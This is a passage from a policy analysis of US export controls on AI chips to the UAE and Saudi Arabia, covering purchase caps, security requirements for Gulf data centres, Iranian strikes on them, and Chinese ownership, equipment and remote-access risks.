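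BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that it would count a trusted company's allocation separately from the country's cap. If G42 had qualified, its 320,000 chips would not have counted against the UAE's cap of 50,000, and Microsoft and Google could each have added up to 7% of their own computing power. Together, these allowances could have brought many hundreds of thousands of chips to the Gulf, divided among several companies.

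The Trump administration's approvals of November 2025 were each for 87,500 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what a qualifying company could have bought under the Biden rule. The plans for later years are larger. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that G42 was set to receive vastly more computing power than the Biden rule would have allowed. That would be true if G42 had failed to qualify and had to share the country cap. If it had qualified, its planned 500,000 H100-equivalents over two years would have been a little over one and a half times its allocation.

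Companies never had to comply with the caps, because BIS abandoned the rule two days before compliance was due. BIS did not formally rescind most of it until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

Even supporters of the caps wanted to change some of the numbers. A week before the Gulf deals, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, recommended dropping the 7% limit for each country because they thought it added little security beyond the 25% limit and the rule's other requirements. They also wanted to cut the licence-free allowance from 1,700 H100-equivalents to about 300, then double it each year for three years. Because the allowance applied to each company, a buyer could set up several shell companies and collect a large stock without a licence.

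### Who owns and runs the chips

A government can more easily direct 400,000 chips to a single project if one state-backed company holds them all than if five competitors split them. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so the company cannot easily separate its commercial decisions from the state's. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that giving a Gulf company sole control over large numbers of chips would limit Washington's ability to prevent malicious use or later diversion. They prefer to divide the chips among several competitors, which would also bring more commercial products to market.

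If Washington chooses a few companies for large shipments, the two analysts suggest requiring joint ventures with American companies or using subsidiaries of large American companies. US officials would then have a company they could hold accountable if chips disappeared. But a joint venture would not determine which country has the final say over the AI systems in the building, and American companies often cannot see what their customers do with rented chips.

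A data centre run entirely by an American company carries less risk still, but it can help move the industry abroad. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted a race in which every developer would feel pressure to use cheap Gulf energy and capital because its competitors did. The later financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues gives this some support. Before accounting for the war with Iran, it put the lifetime value of a 100 MW data centre in the UAE about 3.5% above that of an American one. The 2025 article proposed letting American companies build some sites with local partners, keeping their largest operations out of the Gulf, and selling Emirati companies only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

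American ownership also leaves the host government some power, such as taxing and inspecting the site and requiring the operator to work with local partners or store data in the country. But the government does not automatically control the models there, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model on a local server soon falls behind without updates from its developer.

A limit based on ownership has to specify which kind of ownership counts. BIS's guidance on the diffusion rule recognised that one company may own the building, another the chips, and others may handle security or use the computing power. BIS wanted the owner of the chips to apply for trusted status. Under that test, the American customer in Humain's October 2026 plan would make little difference. If Humain owned the chips and rented out 50 MW of them, they would still count as Humain's, and the company could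 use them for its own models when the contract ended.

### The planned split in the UAE

The preliminary agreement of May 2025 would give G42 20% of the UAE's chips, or 100,000 a year, and American companies the other 400,000. But the first licences covered only chips that US companies would operate, with none for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. G42 could not buy its own until the November 2025 approval.

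According to Tom's Hardware, some US officials and lawmakers objected that Washington had raised the annual limit from an earlier proposal of 100,000 chips to 500,000 without asking for tighter security in return. The split partly addresses this objection, because most of the increase would go to companies under American control. But G42's 20% share would be 100,000 chips, as many as the entire earlier proposal. The percentage alone also doesn't cap the number of chips G42 could receive. If American companies took a million chips a year, G42 could take 250,000 and still have 20% of the total.

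### Pooling and rival suppliers

Even if chips are divided among companies, a Gulf government that wanted one enormous model could order its companies to pool their chips, or seize data centres that foreign companies own. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say this possibility is why the country's total matters as well as each company's share. They also think that nationalising data centres and combining them would be difficult. The government would need fast connections between sites and staff who could run someone else's systems, and Washington would probably notice and stop further sales.

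BIS already counts chips in "linked data centers" together under its November 2026 rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and workloads as one. A cap could use the same test. Five sites with 50,000 chips each would then count as one site of 250,000 if their operators linked them, even if five different companies owned them.

Another objection is that caps will send buyers to China, though this is not yet a serious threat for the Gulf's largest plans. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China produced 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will produce only 1% to 2% as many in 2026, so no Chinese supplier could replace the 600,000 chips in Humain's plan. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy themselves warned, however, that drastic US limits on exports to every country would give other governments a strong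 reason to help Chinese chipmakers catch up.

The objection is stronger for small orders. A ministry that wanted 3,000 chips could plausibly buy them from Huawei, and the United States would gain little by refusing, since 3,000 chips are far too few for frontier training. A high cap with easy approval below it would therefore lose fewer customers than a low one. Washington would need to reconsider this if Chinese production grew quickly.

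### The limits in force

In early 2026 the Trump administration considered imposing heavier obligations on larger chip purchases. Under a draft rule that Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported on in March, installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could be exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter monitored them and the buyer used software that prevented the chips from being connected into larger clusters. Foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, as Washington already required of Saudi Arabia. US export control officials might also visit installations of up to 200,000 chips.

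The draft's top step applied when one company owned more than 200,000 GB300s in one country. The host government would then have to take part in the approval, make strict security commitments and invest in American AI infrastructure, according to TrendForce, a market research firm citing Bloomberg. At the ratio of 2.5, 200,000 GB300s are 500,000 H100-equivalents, not far above Carnegie's threshold of 400,000, which also applied to a single owner. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

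The July 2026 rule for the UAE sets no cap for anyone on the approved-entity list, and its Federal Register text does not mention the 20% split. BIS describes the rule as consistent with the May 2025 framework, so the two governments may still treat 500,000 chips a year and the split as targets. But if G42 bought 300,000 chips next year and American companies bought 100,000, those totals would not break the published rule.

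BIS could have included a numerical limit, as it did in its January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip sales to China. That rule limits shipments of each product to 50% of the quantity that goes to customers for use in the United States.

BIS can still set a chip limit in each licence for unlisted Emirati companies and all Saudi buyers. Humain's only published limit is 35,000 GB300s, from November 2025. If the 27,000 chips in its October plan are in addition to the first 18,000, Humain will have 45,000 and will probably need another approval before the second phase is complete.

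## Security requirements for the data centres

Even a carefully chosen buyer can suffer a security breach, so a Gulf data centre has to protect its hardware, the weights of any models stored there, and its customers' data, such as bank transactions or patient records.

Hackers working from abroad can copy model weights and data but can't take the servers. An employee with a badge and a password might be able to do both. The host state can order a company to let it in, or it can seize the building. Armed attackers mostly destroy things rather than steal them. A measure that works well against one of these threats may be useless against another. Encryption, for example, does not protect a data centre from a missile.

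### The standards behind the Carnegie terms

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would apply their cybersecurity terms to large data centres that develop or deploy advanced AI models. These centres would have to follow the US National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely and meet standards equivalent to those for federal contractors that handle unclassified data.

The guidance is NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else, as a Gulf operator hosting an American model would. In the accompanying press release, NSA (2024) names defence companies and owners of national security systems as the intended users.

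An operator following the guidance would encrypt model weights and keep the encryption keys in a separate security device. It would store the weights in an isolated part of the network and require two people to act together to access them, so that one bribed technician could not copy a model. Administrators would log in from dedicated workstations using phishing-resistant authentication. Outside experts would try to break in before the system went live, and staff could cut all incoming connections during a serious attack.

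Much of this is advice, and some of it is loosely worded. The guidance recommends hardware protections for weights "as feasible" and that organisations adapt its measures to their own circumstances, so an operator could skip an expensive measure and still claim to have followed the document. A licence condition would need to specify which measures are compulsory.

The contractor standard is harder to identify because the two analysts do not name it. They could mean SP 800-171, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for contractors' own computer systems that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. It requires contractors to restrict access, screen staff, keep logs, control visitors and prepare for security incidents. Or they could mean FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. Its strictest level, FedRAMP High, covers unclassified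 data whose loss could cause severe or catastrophic harm, and takes its requirements from a larger NIST catalogue, SP 800-53.

FedRAMP High is the better fit for a company renting out computing power, and BIS chose it for its own data centre guidelines. A licence that required only "contractor-level security" would let the operator choose the easier standard. In *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, a Washington Institute for Near East Policy paper, Dent and Rumley (2024) had already urged the US government to specify security requirements for chip exports.

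### Would they stop a well-resourced state?

The security requirements would probably not stop a foreign intelligence service that was determined to get in. No public test settles the question, but the requirements appear to be designed for lesser threats. The NSA guidance is aligned with a set of federal cybersecurity goals that it describes as a minimum, meant to counter the most common and impactful threats. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a frontier model could spend years trying to get it, exploit software flaws that nobody else knew about, and recruit data centre staff. The contractor standards are also for unclassified data. The US government requires stronger protection for its own secrets, even though a frontier model may be worth more to a rival than many of them.

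The standards would still make theft slower and more expensive. A spy would have to recruit two employees instead of one, and a stolen disk would be worthless without the encryption keys. That may be enough to stop a criminal group or a state with modest capabilities.

The security requirements offer much less protection against the host government. Cybersecurity standards assume that the operator wants to keep intruders out and that local law supports it in doing so. Emirati authorities could order both key holders to unlock the model weights. At G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, the order might even come from inside the company.

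Moving the encryption keys abroad would help, because the authorities could not read any disks they seized. But a model has to be decrypted in memory while it runs, so its weights would still be exposed at that point. It would be safer to keep the most valuable weights out of buildings that the host state or its companies control.

### The validated end-user programme

BIS has published a much fuller set of requirements than Carnegie's. In October 2024 it extended its validated end-user programme, which had covered only China and India, to data centres in other countries. An approved centre can receive chips without a separate licence for each export. Chavez describes the programme as voluntary, and a company that BIS turns down can still apply for ordinary licences. BIS expected about ten applications under the rule (Federal Register, 2024).

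BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires an applicant to describe its ownership, its dealings with governments and armed forces, its network and its service providers. A company from outside the United States and its close allies must also list current and potential customers, unless the law prevents it. The applicant must explain who can enter the building, who can log in, and how it would investigate an incident. The approved-entity list for the UAE is a separate document, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740.

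It must also state how much computing power each intended use requires. Officials would have good reason to question an order of 50,000 GB300s for a hospital booking service, which would need far fewer.

Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy review the application. They consider whether the host government has given assurances about safe use of the technology, and they may visit the site before deciding. The applicant must accept further on-site reviews after approval. BIS then sends a letter with conditions for that centre, and it can later suspend or revoke the approval.

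The most specific requirements are in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, introduced with the AI diffusion rule in January 2025. The supplement was still in the codified regulations in late August 2026, but BIS rescinded most of the diffusion rule that November, so an operator should check whether the supplement remains in force. Officials could copy its terms into a licence whether or not it does.

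For cybersecurity, the supplement requires FedRAMP High plus several NIST controls, including test break-ins at the building. An independent assessor that has already certified a FedRAMP High cloud provider must certify compliance every year. BIS also made the NSA's guidance mandatory by requiring compliance with "all best practices" in it.

The operator must also store the weights of the most advanced models on devices that no other organisation uses, and must limit how fast data can leave through every interface that gives access to those weights. If an interface is fast enough for someone to extract the whole model in six months or less, it may offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering customers' queries.

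This threshold is strict. If the weights take up one terabyte (a trillion bytes), spreading them over six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, gives a limit of roughly 63,000 bytes a second. A busy chatbot service can easily send out more text than that. Most commercial services would therefore have to use the narrow kind of interface, and an engineer could not have a general-purpose connection to the same machine at normal network speeds.

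The physical rules ban windows in the main server areas and require either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator must install mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering, and meet three sections of a Defense Department building standard written for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The requirements also cover shipping, with vetted shipping companies, a documented chain of custody and an inventory on delivery.

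Anyone who enters the data centre without an escort must pass vetting. The operator should not consider people who have worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, or for companies on certain US restriction lists. Former employees of other Chinese companies need extra checks but are not automatically excluded. The operator must also run a programme to detect insider threats, because an employment history does not show whether someone is later bribed or threatened.

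BIS dealt with the host-state problem mainly by restricting where model weights could be stored. Under the supplement, a Gulf data centre may store the most advanced models only if its owner or operator is headquartered in the United States or a close US ally. A centre both owned and run by G42 or Humain could not store them, but Microsoft could still host them in Abu Dhabi. The supplement also requires procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips", but does not explain how a private company could prevent a government from seizing them.

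The programme's conditions lapse in the same way as ordinary licence conditions, so the July 2026 rule would have released G42 from them too.

No Gulf data centre is publicly known to have used the programme. BIS publishes the names and approved sites of validated end users (Federal Register, 2025), so participation would normally be public. G42's public statements refer to export licences instead. The company now has little reason to apply, since it can receive chips without opening its buildings to a review. Humain has more reason, because an approval would spare its suppliers repeated licence applications.

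### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 has its own security system, the Regulated Technology Environment. When the US government approved its chip purchases in November 2025, G42 (2025) announced that this system would govern the chips' use and that it was "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. It is unclear from this phrase which guidelines G42 meant, or whether BIS approved the whole system or only its use for particular licences.

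G42 gave a fuller description in February 2026, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). It called the environment a "gold standard", developed under the guidance of the US and Emirati governments. In the same announcement, G42 said it intended to build a system for tracking the location and use of chips.

| Subject | BIS data centre guidelines | G42's environment, as publicly described |
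|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity standard | FedRAMP High, extra NIST controls and all NSA best practices | Controls aligned with "NIST SP 800-53 principles" |
| Independent assessment | Yearly, by an accredited firm | No regular certification described |
| Building | No windows in main server areas; patrols or intrusion detection | "Robust" physical access controls |
| Staff | Named grounds for exclusion and an insider-threat programme | Screening and strict authorisation |
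| Model weights | Dedicated devices and limits on data leaving | No separate rules described |
| Seizure of chips | Procedures required | Not mentioned |

The two systems cover many of the same areas, but G42's description is too general to show whether they are equally strict. The NIST catalogue has separate sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and a company could align itself with the catalogue's "principles" at any of those levels. G42 may well do more than it discloses. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* reported in 2024 that G42 had hired US Defense Department contractors to look for weaknesses in its data centre defences. But G42 chose and paid those testers, and a one-off test does not replace a yearly certificate that BIS can read.

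The licence obligations behind the environment have lapsed, but BIS could restore some assurance by requiring an independent FedRAMP High assessment as a condition of renewing G42's approval in April 2027. If the environment is as good as G42 claims, it should pass without difficulty.

### The Iranian strikes

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) describes fires at the sites and banking app failures across the region. Drones also struck an Amazon centre in Bahrain. Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East, according to *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Joseph Farsakh's commentary for the Center for Strategic and International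 Studies.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. Most belonged to American companies, but Responsible Statecraft notes that G42 was on the list too.

Iran attacked the Bahrain site again on 21 July. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Tehran claimed to have used cruise missiles. Satellite images showed extensive damage, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), which counted at least five data centres in the region that Iran or the United States had attacked. (CNN dates the first Bahrain attack to 30 April, while other accounts put it in early March.)

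Two damaged Amazon sites, one in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain, were still mostly offline in mid-September, and the company had given no date for finishing repairs. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) also reported that OpenAI, which was supposed to be the first tenant of the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus, had not signed a lease.

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written as war loomed, warned that data centres would be exposed to attacks like the 2019 drone strikes on Saudi oil facilities, which disrupted nearly half the kingdom's production. BIS's guidelines, which include patrols and windowless rooms, mainly address intruders. But they also require the operator to analyse an adversary's ability to damage its assets, so BIS could ask for an assessment of missile and drone attacks without adding a new requirement.

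### What physical protection can a condition demand?

An export condition cannot sensibly require a company to provide air defence. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, considers both dedicated defences around data centres and reliance on national missile defence. Either would depend on the host government and probably on American help. Washington could negotiate such protection in an agreement between governments, but it would make little sense to penalise Humain if the Saudi air force failed to stop a drone.

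Soliman is optimistic about air defence. He cites figures through 6 May showing that 150 of 2,201 Iranian ballistic missiles and 253 of 5,208 drones got through, a defensive success rate of about 93% against missiles and 95% against drones. He concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible".

Those rates are less reassuring for a single large target. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, an attacker that sends 20 at one campus has a 64% chance of at least one hit. One drone will not destroy a campus, but it may cause a long outage by hitting its power or cooling equipment. Soliman puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing at $30 billion to $50 billion, so an attacker may consider one hit worth many failed attempts.

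Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that little can be done to harden data centres against bombs and drones, but Soliman recommends earth banks, stronger structures, backup power and cooling, and spreading capacity across several sites. Both can be right, because an earth bank may protect a generator from a near miss but will not protect a server hall from a direct hit by a cruise missile.

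Spreading the data centres across several sites would probably help most, but it conflicts with the Emirati plan to put 5 GW on one campus of about 19 square kilometres. It would also make security harder, because five sites need five sets of guards and five inspections, and a model copied to all five could be stolen from any of them. Backups in another country are a better solution for customer data. The developer of a frontier model can keep a master copy of the weights in the United States and accept that the Gulf service may go down.

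An export condition could reasonably require the operator to:

- assess the risk of armed attack before choosing a site, and update the assessment as the threat changes
- separate backup power and cooling from the main systems, so that one hit does not disable both
- keep recoverable copies of essential customer data outside the region, where local law permits
- secure a damaged building and account for every chip in it before removing any equipment

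The last requirement addresses diversion as much as war. After a strike, an operator could report 2,000 chips as destroyed and sell the ones that still work. Theft would also be easier, because contractors and emergency crews would be moving through a building whose locks and cameras might no longer work. BIS's data centre guidelines already require operators to report lost or damaged chips regularly, but after an attack an operator should count the surviving chips without waiting for the next half-yearly report.

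Washington can write such terms into a Saudi licence, but G42 and the American companies on the UAE list no longer need one.

### Do the strikes undermine the case for Gulf sites?

Soliman argues that the Gulf still has the long-term state capital, cheap energy and useful location that made it attractive before the war. A signal takes about 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. He also expects the threat to strengthen Gulf governments' commitment, as decades of pressure from Beijing strengthened Taiwan's commitment to its chip industry. The investment company Brookfield has confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar will go ahead.

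This is good evidence that Gulf governments will keep building, but weaker evidence that American companies should put their own systems there or that Washington should want them to. Soliman concedes that US cloud companies have less tolerance for damage and long outages, and he wrote in May, before the second strike on Bahrain. Gulf money can cover much of a company's financial loss but does not restore its service. OpenAI's unsigned lease fits the more cautious view, though the delay may have other causes.

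In a commentary for CSIS, Farsakh argues that siding with Washington made Gulf states more vulnerable, and that they will now seek more independence. Yet he doesn't expect them to redirect their technology investment. If he is right, the data centres will still be built, but their owners may be less willing to accept American conditions without a promise of protection in return.

Muhammad Saad, writing for Responsible Statecraft, puts more of the blame on how Washington used the infrastructure. He cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the war. Iran justified the July attack by calling Amazon a cloud provider for US military intelligence.

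His argument suggests requiring the American side to keep military work out of commercial data centres in the Gulf. That might weaken the legal case for attacking them, but it might not change Iran's behaviour much, because Iran would have little reason to believe a promise it could not check. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that an Amazon site "might as well have an American flag" on it, and that data centres carry no sticker showing whether they hold military data.

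The strikes are a bigger problem for some uses of Gulf sites than for others. Soliman's point about distance applies to services for nearby users. These users get faster responses and can switch to a slower server elsewhere during an outage. Training a frontier model gains almost nothing from being close to Mumbai, and it concentrates expensive chips and valuable model weights in one place for months. The war therefore strengthens the case for selling the Gulf enough chips for regional services while keeping the largest training clusters, and anything the US military depends on, somewhere else.

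## Links to China: ownership, equipment, re-export and remote use

Even a well-guarded data centre in the Gulf can help China if a Chinese investor owns part of the operator, a Chinese supplier maintains its network, its used chips end up in China, or a Chinese developer rents its computing power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose a condition for each of these channels. Washington's concerns about these channels have centred on G42, which had extensive Chinese ties until 2024.

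### G42's Chinese ties

*Notes from the UAE* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) reports that G42 held stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, and was deeply involved in China's technology and biotechnology sectors. G42 sold the stakes in 2024, which helped clear the way for Microsoft's investment later that year. But Lawfare reports that control of the stakes passed to a new investment vehicle under the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42.

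A more serious allegation is that G42 gave Huawei technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. US intelligence agencies reportedly learned of this in 2022 but have not published their evidence. G42 has denied having connections to the Chinese government or its military industry, and no US agency has publicly found that the company diverted American chips.

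BIS approved G42 by name in July 2026, which suggests that US officials now consider the risk acceptable but is weak evidence about what happened in 2022. Just Security suggests other motives for the approval, including a reward for Emirati support in the war with Iran, and notes that President Trump's family has financial ties to G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency company.

### Chinese ownership and finance

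The Carnegie condition would require any company receiving large quantities of chips to cut its financial and ownership ties to people and entities in China, Russia and other US adversaries. For example, a Chinese investment firm could not own part of a company building a major data centre with US chips. Shareholders can appoint directors, see confidential plans and press for favours, and large lenders can do much the same.

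G42's stake in ByteDance was a different kind of connection, because G42 stood to gain if ByteDance did well but ByteDance had no say in how G42 was run. The Carnegie wording covers both kinds and, read literally, would also cover an account at a Chinese bank. A licence would need more precise terms, such as a ban on Chinese shareholdings above 5%, Chinese board seats, and Chinese loans secured against the chips.

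US law already has a narrower ownership test. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. Some exporters may have thought this requirement lapsed when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule. BIS clarified in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had stayed in force and applies to recipients in third countries such as the UAE (Mondaq, 2026). Exporters therefore have to find out who ultimately owns a customer before shipping. BIS directed companies that may have broken the rule to its voluntary disclosure procedure.

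This test misses many Chinese ties that the Carnegie condition would catch. An Emirati company that was 30% owned by a Chinese fund, or that had a Chinese loan, would still have an Emirati headquarters and ultimate parent. Even after G42's promised conversion into a mostly American-owned company, a Chinese investor could hold some of the remaining shares unless the terms forbade it.

### Megaspeed

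The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows how hard an ownership check can be. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the company's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg also said Megaspeed was spun off from a Chinese gaming business and had become Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips.

Megaspeed changed owners twice in 2023. In March it dropped its old name, 7Road International, and passed to Huang Le Limited. In November it passed to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company. The same Singaporean is the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm. A Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian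 subsidiaries.

According to a chronology published by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. BIS did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, the public list of companies that need a licence for US goods, until 23 November 2026, about seventeen months after the visit. It added six related companies, including Swiftdata and the Alibaba company, at the same time.

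So far none of this amounts to a finding that Megaspeed diverted chips. BIS acted because of a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion occurred. Singapore's police found no offence, although investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

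Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put much of the blame on Nvidia, asking whether it had known its client, in remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee its export compliance. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, returned to the job on the day the US blacklisted Megaspeed.

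Whatever investigators conclude, an ownership check from April 2023 would have been out of date by December. A check that stopped at the registered parent would have shown a Singapore company with a Singaporean director, but not the financing. A Gulf licence could require the buyer to disclose its ultimate owners and major lenders before each delivery and report any change within a few days.

The lesson applies least to G42 and Humain, because their backers are well known. It applies more to smaller Gulf companies seeking licences or places on the approved-entity list, and most to the customers who rent computing power from G42 and Humain.

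### Huawei and ZTE equipment

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also propose requiring chip recipients to remove technology from China and other adversaries, such as networking equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Suppliers often repair switches and routers and update their software, which gives the suppliers' staff access to the network. An intelligence service that can give orders to those staff has the same access. Encryption hides the content of the traffic, but a hostile supplier could still see where it goes or cut it off.

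The condition is wider than the example and could be read to cover batteries and cooling pumps, which would add cost and delay for little extra security. A better version would ban Chinese equipment only if it carries data or controls access, which includes door locks and cameras.

G42 has removed its Huawei equipment, but its reported ties to Huawei may still have slowed its chip deliveries. Just Security reports that the State Department hinted at continuing concern about sending sensitive technology to the UAE.

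Humain launched only in 2025. Any pledges it has made to Washington about Chinese suppliers are presumably among its licence conditions, which remain unpublished. Even if Humain keeps Huawei equipment out of its own buildings, the Saudi state has not cut ties with the company. According to Lawfare, Huawei's cloud business was helping the Saudi government build a big data platform in Riyadh in 2025. The UAE has similar arrangements, and its TAMM platform for government services ran on the cloud of Tencent, another Chinese company.

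An equipment ban that covers only the data centre therefore leaves a gap. If a Saudi ministry ran an American AI model at Humain and stored the results on a Huawei cloud, its data would end up on Chinese equipment even though the chips and model weights stayed in a data centre without any. Lawfare considers a complete break with Chinese AI technology unrealistic and suggests asking Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud services with American ones in strategic areas.

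That seems about right for sensitive government work. A countrywide ban on Huawei would be a much bigger request than a ban inside one campus, and inspectors could not easily verify it. An export licence can reasonably cover every network device up to the point where encrypted traffic leaves the operator's control, and it can require the operator to disclose any connection to a Chinese cloud.

### Consent for re-export

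Under the Carnegie terms, a company would need US authorisation before re-exporting chips or transferring them to anyone else. The EAR already require a licence to re-export AI chips to China, so the condition would tighten controls most for destinations that face looser rules. Re-exports to many countries may need no licence now that BIS has repealed the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement.

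If Humain wanted to move 2,000 used GB300s to a partner's data centre in such a country in 2029, a consent condition in its original licence would let BIS ask who would run the data centre, who would rent the chips and what would happen to them next. Without that condition, BIS might learn of the move only afterwards.

Chips can also change owners without being moved, if an operator sells the subsidiary that owns them or defaults on a loan secured against them. The condition should cover both cases. It should also cover the disposal of old chips, because the Blackwell chips that reached Humain in December 2025 could be replaced from late 2028. The operator could destroy them, return them to the manufacturer or sell them to a buyer that BIS has approved. BIS may have loosened its controls on Blackwell chips by then, as it already has for the H200.

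BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 supports this condition. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies to later re-exports and transfers within a country, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. It also applies to covered US chips built into a foreign product, however small their share of the product's value.

Consent conditions do not stop smugglers, who will not ask for consent. The Commerce and Justice departments report that under the Trump administration prosecutors have charged seventeen defendants, in six investigations, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. These are charges rather than convictions, and the departments did not connect them to the Gulf. Still, they cast doubt on David Sacks's view that AI hardware is so bulky that diversion is easy to prevent. Consent terms mainly constrain companies that want to keep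 buying chips, and finding those that ignore the terms depends on counting and tracking the chips.

### Remote access: what the rules cover

The May 2026 guidance applies to companies that receive chips, so it does not cover a customer who rents computing remotely from Shanghai. BIS still treated remote use as outside the EAR then. It also told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice, provided they otherwise complied with the rules.

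The November rule changed this for large rentals by requiring a licence to supply data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 300 GB300s, or less than 1% of what each Gulf buyer could purchase under the November 2025 approvals.

| Transaction in the UAE | Does the Chinese link trigger a licence requirement? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Dubai office buys 100 GB300s | Yes, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 |
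| The same office rents 100 GB300s from a data centre with no other Chinese customers | No, because the rental is below the November threshold |
| The same office rents 1,000 GB300s | Yes, under the November rule |
| An Emirati company with a 30% Chinese shareholder buys 100 GB300s | No, because its headquarters and ultimate parent are Emirati |

The separate controls on military and intelligence uses can apply whatever the size of the rental.

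It is not entirely clear how operators should count computing power towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to computing power for "companies", while *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, refers to "an entity". If ten Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s from one data centre, the total would be above the threshold, but each customer would be well below it. Morrison Foerster lists how to add up computing power among the points companies should consider commenting on before 19 January 2027.

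The firm also warns that, in the rule, BIS made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. A Gulf operator that relied on the old position could still face questions about its past rentals.

### How much remote use should Washington forbid?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would bar Chinese customers from using the exported chips to train advanced models or for military or intelligence purposes, but would not cut them off from cloud services altogether. A Chinese airline, for example, could still run its bookings through a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

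They give two reasons for not completely barring Chinese companies from foreign clouds. Chinese companies that use these clouds stay dependent on them, which benefits the United States. Shutting them out would also divide the digital world further and undercut Washington's long defence of an open internet.

Those who want tighter limits argue that a Chinese company barred from buying a GB300 should not be allowed to rent one. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy", in remarks reported in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

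A full bar may also be easier to enforce than a ban on training. An operator knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but often cannot tell what the customer does with them. To enforce a ban on training, it might have to inspect customers' work, which many would refuse to allow. Under a full bar, the operator needs to know only who the customer is, although the Megaspeed case suggests that even this can be difficult. Harmless rentals also help Chinese AI developers indirectly, because a company that runs its chatbot on rented chips in Riyadh can use its scarce chips at home for training.

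The two sides disagree less than it appears, because the lawmakers object to remote use of advanced AI chips, while a booking system or an online shop can run mostly on ordinary processors. A ban limited to AI chips would not affect most of the open internet. It would still hurt some ordinary businesses, because more and more services include AI features that need such chips, and it would send those businesses to Chinese clouds.

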